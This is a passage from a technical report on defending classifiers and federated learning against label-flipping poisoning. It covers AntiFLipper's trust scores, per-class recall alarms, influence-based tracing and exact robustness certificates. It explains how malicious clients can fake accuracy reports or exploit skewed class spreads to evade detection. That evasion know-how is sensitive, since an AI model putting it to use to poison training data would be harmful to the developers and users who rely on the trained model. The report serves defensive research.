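Suppose again that the model recognises 90% of cars and 40% of cats. An honest client whose data is 80% cats should report 50% accuracy, and if it does, its $r_j$ is zero. Another client's data is actually 80% cars, but the client has labelled some of them "cat", so its recorded mix is 55% cars and 45% cats. The expected accuracy for that mix is 67.5%. If the model never mistakes a car for a cat, the client reports 57.5%, so its $r_j$ is −10 points, although its accuracy is higher than the honest client's.

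A second check compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the median of all clients' updates. The server combines the results of both checks into a trust score, gives less weight to clients with lower scores, and excludes a client after six warnings. It never excludes more than 40% of all clients.

#### Results with 40% of clients malicious

The main test on photographs had 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and three training runs. "Moderate" and "strong" skew describe how unevenly the classes were spread over the clients. Under strong skew, a few clients could hold most of the examples of a class.

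| Spread of classes | Attackers' reports | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded | Accuracy with AntiFLipper | Accuracy with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate skew | Honest | 24 of 24 | 0% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Moderate skew | Faked | 24 of 24 | 0% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Strong skew | Honest | 23 of 24 | 0% | 49.1% | 43.8% |
| Strong skew | Faked | 1 of 24 | 6% | 43.1% | 43.8% |

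An attacker fakes a report by testing the model on its original, correct labels. Under moderate skew, the direction check still caught every attacker. Under strong skew, both checks failed, and the defence did no better than plain averaging. The direction check failed because honest updates already pointed in very different directions. The accuracy check failed because, for classes held mostly by attackers, the server's estimate of normal accuracy came mostly from the attackers' reports.

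This is a serious gap for attacks on one class. Relabelled circles did harm only when the malicious clients held most of the circles. When only a few clients hold a class, AntiFLipper also has the least evidence from honest clients to compare the malicious ones with.

#### All ten labels, or one

In AntiFLipper's main test, malicious clients swap labels within five pairs of classes, which corrupts every label they hold. A Flip attack on one class would be much harder to see in the reports. If a client has an even mix of ten classes and relabels one, $r_j$ shifts by about a tenth as much as when it relabels everything. Trust changes with the square of the distance from the average client, so the effect on trust would be about a hundredth as large.

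In the closest published test, attackers relabelled a random quarter of their examples. AntiFLipper still excluded all the attackers, but it took until round 39 on average instead of round 15. Relabelling a single class out of ten would give a weaker signal. The direction check might compensate when clients have similar data, because Jebreel and colleagues measured a 69° angle in the last layer for a one-class attack.

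The server could also compare the counts it already has separately for each class, which would make relabelling far more visible than one overall figure would. If a client with equal numbers of cars and trucks relabels all its trucks as cars, it reports no trucks, and half of its "cars" are trucks. If the model still recognised the trucks, its accuracy on that client's "cars" would fall from 90% to about 45%. Comparisons for small classes would be noisy, and faked reports would defeat this check too.

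AntiFLipper also tests the defence of Jebreel and colleagues, under the name LFighter. On photographs, LFighter found all of the attackers when the data were evenly mixed, but only 46% under moderate skew. LFighter is meant to find one victim class and one destination class, so a test that swaps five pairs of classes doesn't settle how the two defences compare against a Flip attack.

### Recall alarms

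After training, a developer can measure the recall of every class and investigate any class whose recall has dropped. *Poisoned Acoustics* recommends alerts for each class after every training run, but doesn't specify how large a drop should trigger one. The calculations below are this report's own.

#### Clean labels for the test

The test labels need to come from a source the attacker can't influence. If a dishonest vendor relabels random trucks in both the training and the test data, the examples still labelled "truck" are a fair sample of trucks, so measured truck recall will still show the damage. But if the vendor relabels every pickup, the test examples labelled "truck" no longer include pickups, and the model can misclassify every pickup without affecting measured truck recall. If the vendor relabels every truck, the test set has no examples from which to calculate truck recall.

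Clean labels for a rare class take a lot of work to collect. If 2.7% of recordings contain trucks, someone has to listen to about 1,850 random recordings to find 50 trucks. Searching only the recordings that the model labels as trucks would be faster, but it would miss the trucks that the model labels as something else, which are the errors the alarm is meant to find.

#### Noise and false alarms

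If a class has 50 test images and a true recall of 80%, its measured recall has a standard error of about 5.7 points. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for that class should set the alarm to trigger below about 71%. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of classes, and is $1-0.95^K$ for $K$ classes that vary independently.

The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of classes, which lowers the alarm level for each class. The table assumes 50 test images and a normal recall of 80% for every class.

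| Classes | Chance of a false alarm, uncorrected | Alarm level after correction | Loss of recall caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 71% | 18 points |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 24 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 61% | 28 points |
| 1,000 | Almost certain, with about 50 alarms | 58% | 31 points |

The correction weakens detection only a little. Even with 1,000 classes, an alarm based on 50 images per class would almost certainly catch an attack that reduced a class's recall to zero, but it would usually miss one that lowered recall by 10 or 15 points.

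A second test can do better than the correction. The developer sets the threshold for every class at 71% recall, then collects and labels 50 new images only for the classes that fall below it. If a class falls below the threshold again, the developer raises the alarm. With ten classes, this lowers the chance of a false alarm from 40% to about 2.5%. If a class's recall has fallen to 60%, the two tests detect the drop about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for a single test at the corrected level.

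These figures treat the normal recall as known. In practice it is estimated from a clean model, and recall varies between training runs, so the alarm level should be lower. Poisoning is harder to detect in a class that the clean model already recognises badly, because its recall has little room to fall.

#### Finding the labels behind an alarm

An alarm shows which class is affected but not which labels are false. The developer can recheck the labels of that class and of the class it is now mistaken for, starting with data from the most recent suppliers. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from a single misclassified test image. The method estimates how much each training example contributed to the error, then repeats the estimate after blurring, rotating or recolouring the image and giving it a random label. The contribution of poisoned examples falls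 consistently across these repeats, so the method flags them and the developer retrains without them. Li and colleagues tested it on backdoors and on an attack aimed at single images. It is not yet known whether it works for a suppressed class, where thousands of correctly labelled examples also resemble the test image.

### What a certificate guarantees

Every defence above can miss an attack. A *robustness certificate* instead proves that no attack of a given size can change a particular prediction. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate one for each test input. For an input $x$, the certificate gives

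$$\tilde r(x)=\text{the most training labels anyone can change without changing the prediction for }x$$

The attacker may change any labels in the training set to anything. "Exact" means that $\tilde r(x)$ is the true limit, so some set of $\tilde r(x)+1$ label changes would alter the prediction.

Finding the limit normally means considering a vast number of possible attacks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by studying infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method based on the similarity between examples. With strong enough regularisation, the prediction becomes a weighted vote, in which each training example's label is weighted by the example's similarity to $x$. With two classes, the attacker's best plan is to relabel the examples that add the most weight to the current prediction first. Counting how many must be relabelled to change the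 prediction gives the certificate.

For example, suppose the votes for "truck" add up to 10 and those for "car" to 6, and the most similar trucks each have a weight of 0.5. Relabelling one of these trucks as "car" moves the totals to 9.5 and 6.5. Four changes produce a tie and a fifth makes "car" win, so if ties go to "truck", the certificate is 4.

A related method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. Earlier work certified such ensembles by assuming that a single false label could change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, this gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts, for test images that the ensemble classified correctly.

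That is 0.4% of the training labels, or 4.4% of one class if the attacker changes labels only in that class. FLIP's attack on trucks used a quarter of a class, which is well beyond that limit. The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real networks approach it as they get wider.

#### From one input to a class

The published results cover whole test sets, so they share the weakness of overall accuracy. A certified accuracy of 75% on ten equally common classes is compatible with no guarantee at all for one of them. But the same certificates do give a guarantee for a class if someone groups them by class. If an attacker changes at most $r$ labels, the recall of class $v$ on its $n_v$ test examples satisfies

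$$R_v\ge\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,y_i=v}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=v\ \text{and}\ \tilde r(x_i)\ge r\big]$$

The bound holds because no attack of that size can change any of the counted predictions. It is conservative because an attacker has to choose one set of changes for all the trucks, and the worst set for one truck may not be the worst for another.

The guarantee also applies if an attacker has already changed some labels when the developer calculates the certificates. If the attacker changed no more than $\tilde r(x)$ labels, the clean labels are within the range that the certificate covers, so a model trained on the clean labels would make the same prediction for $x$. The developer still has to assume some limit on the number of false labels.

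Rare classes will probably get weak certificates from this method. In the weighted vote, a class's score is the total similarity of all its training examples, so a class with few examples tends to score lower, and a few changes may be enough to outvote it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used datasets with classes of roughly equal size, where this problem doesn't arise.
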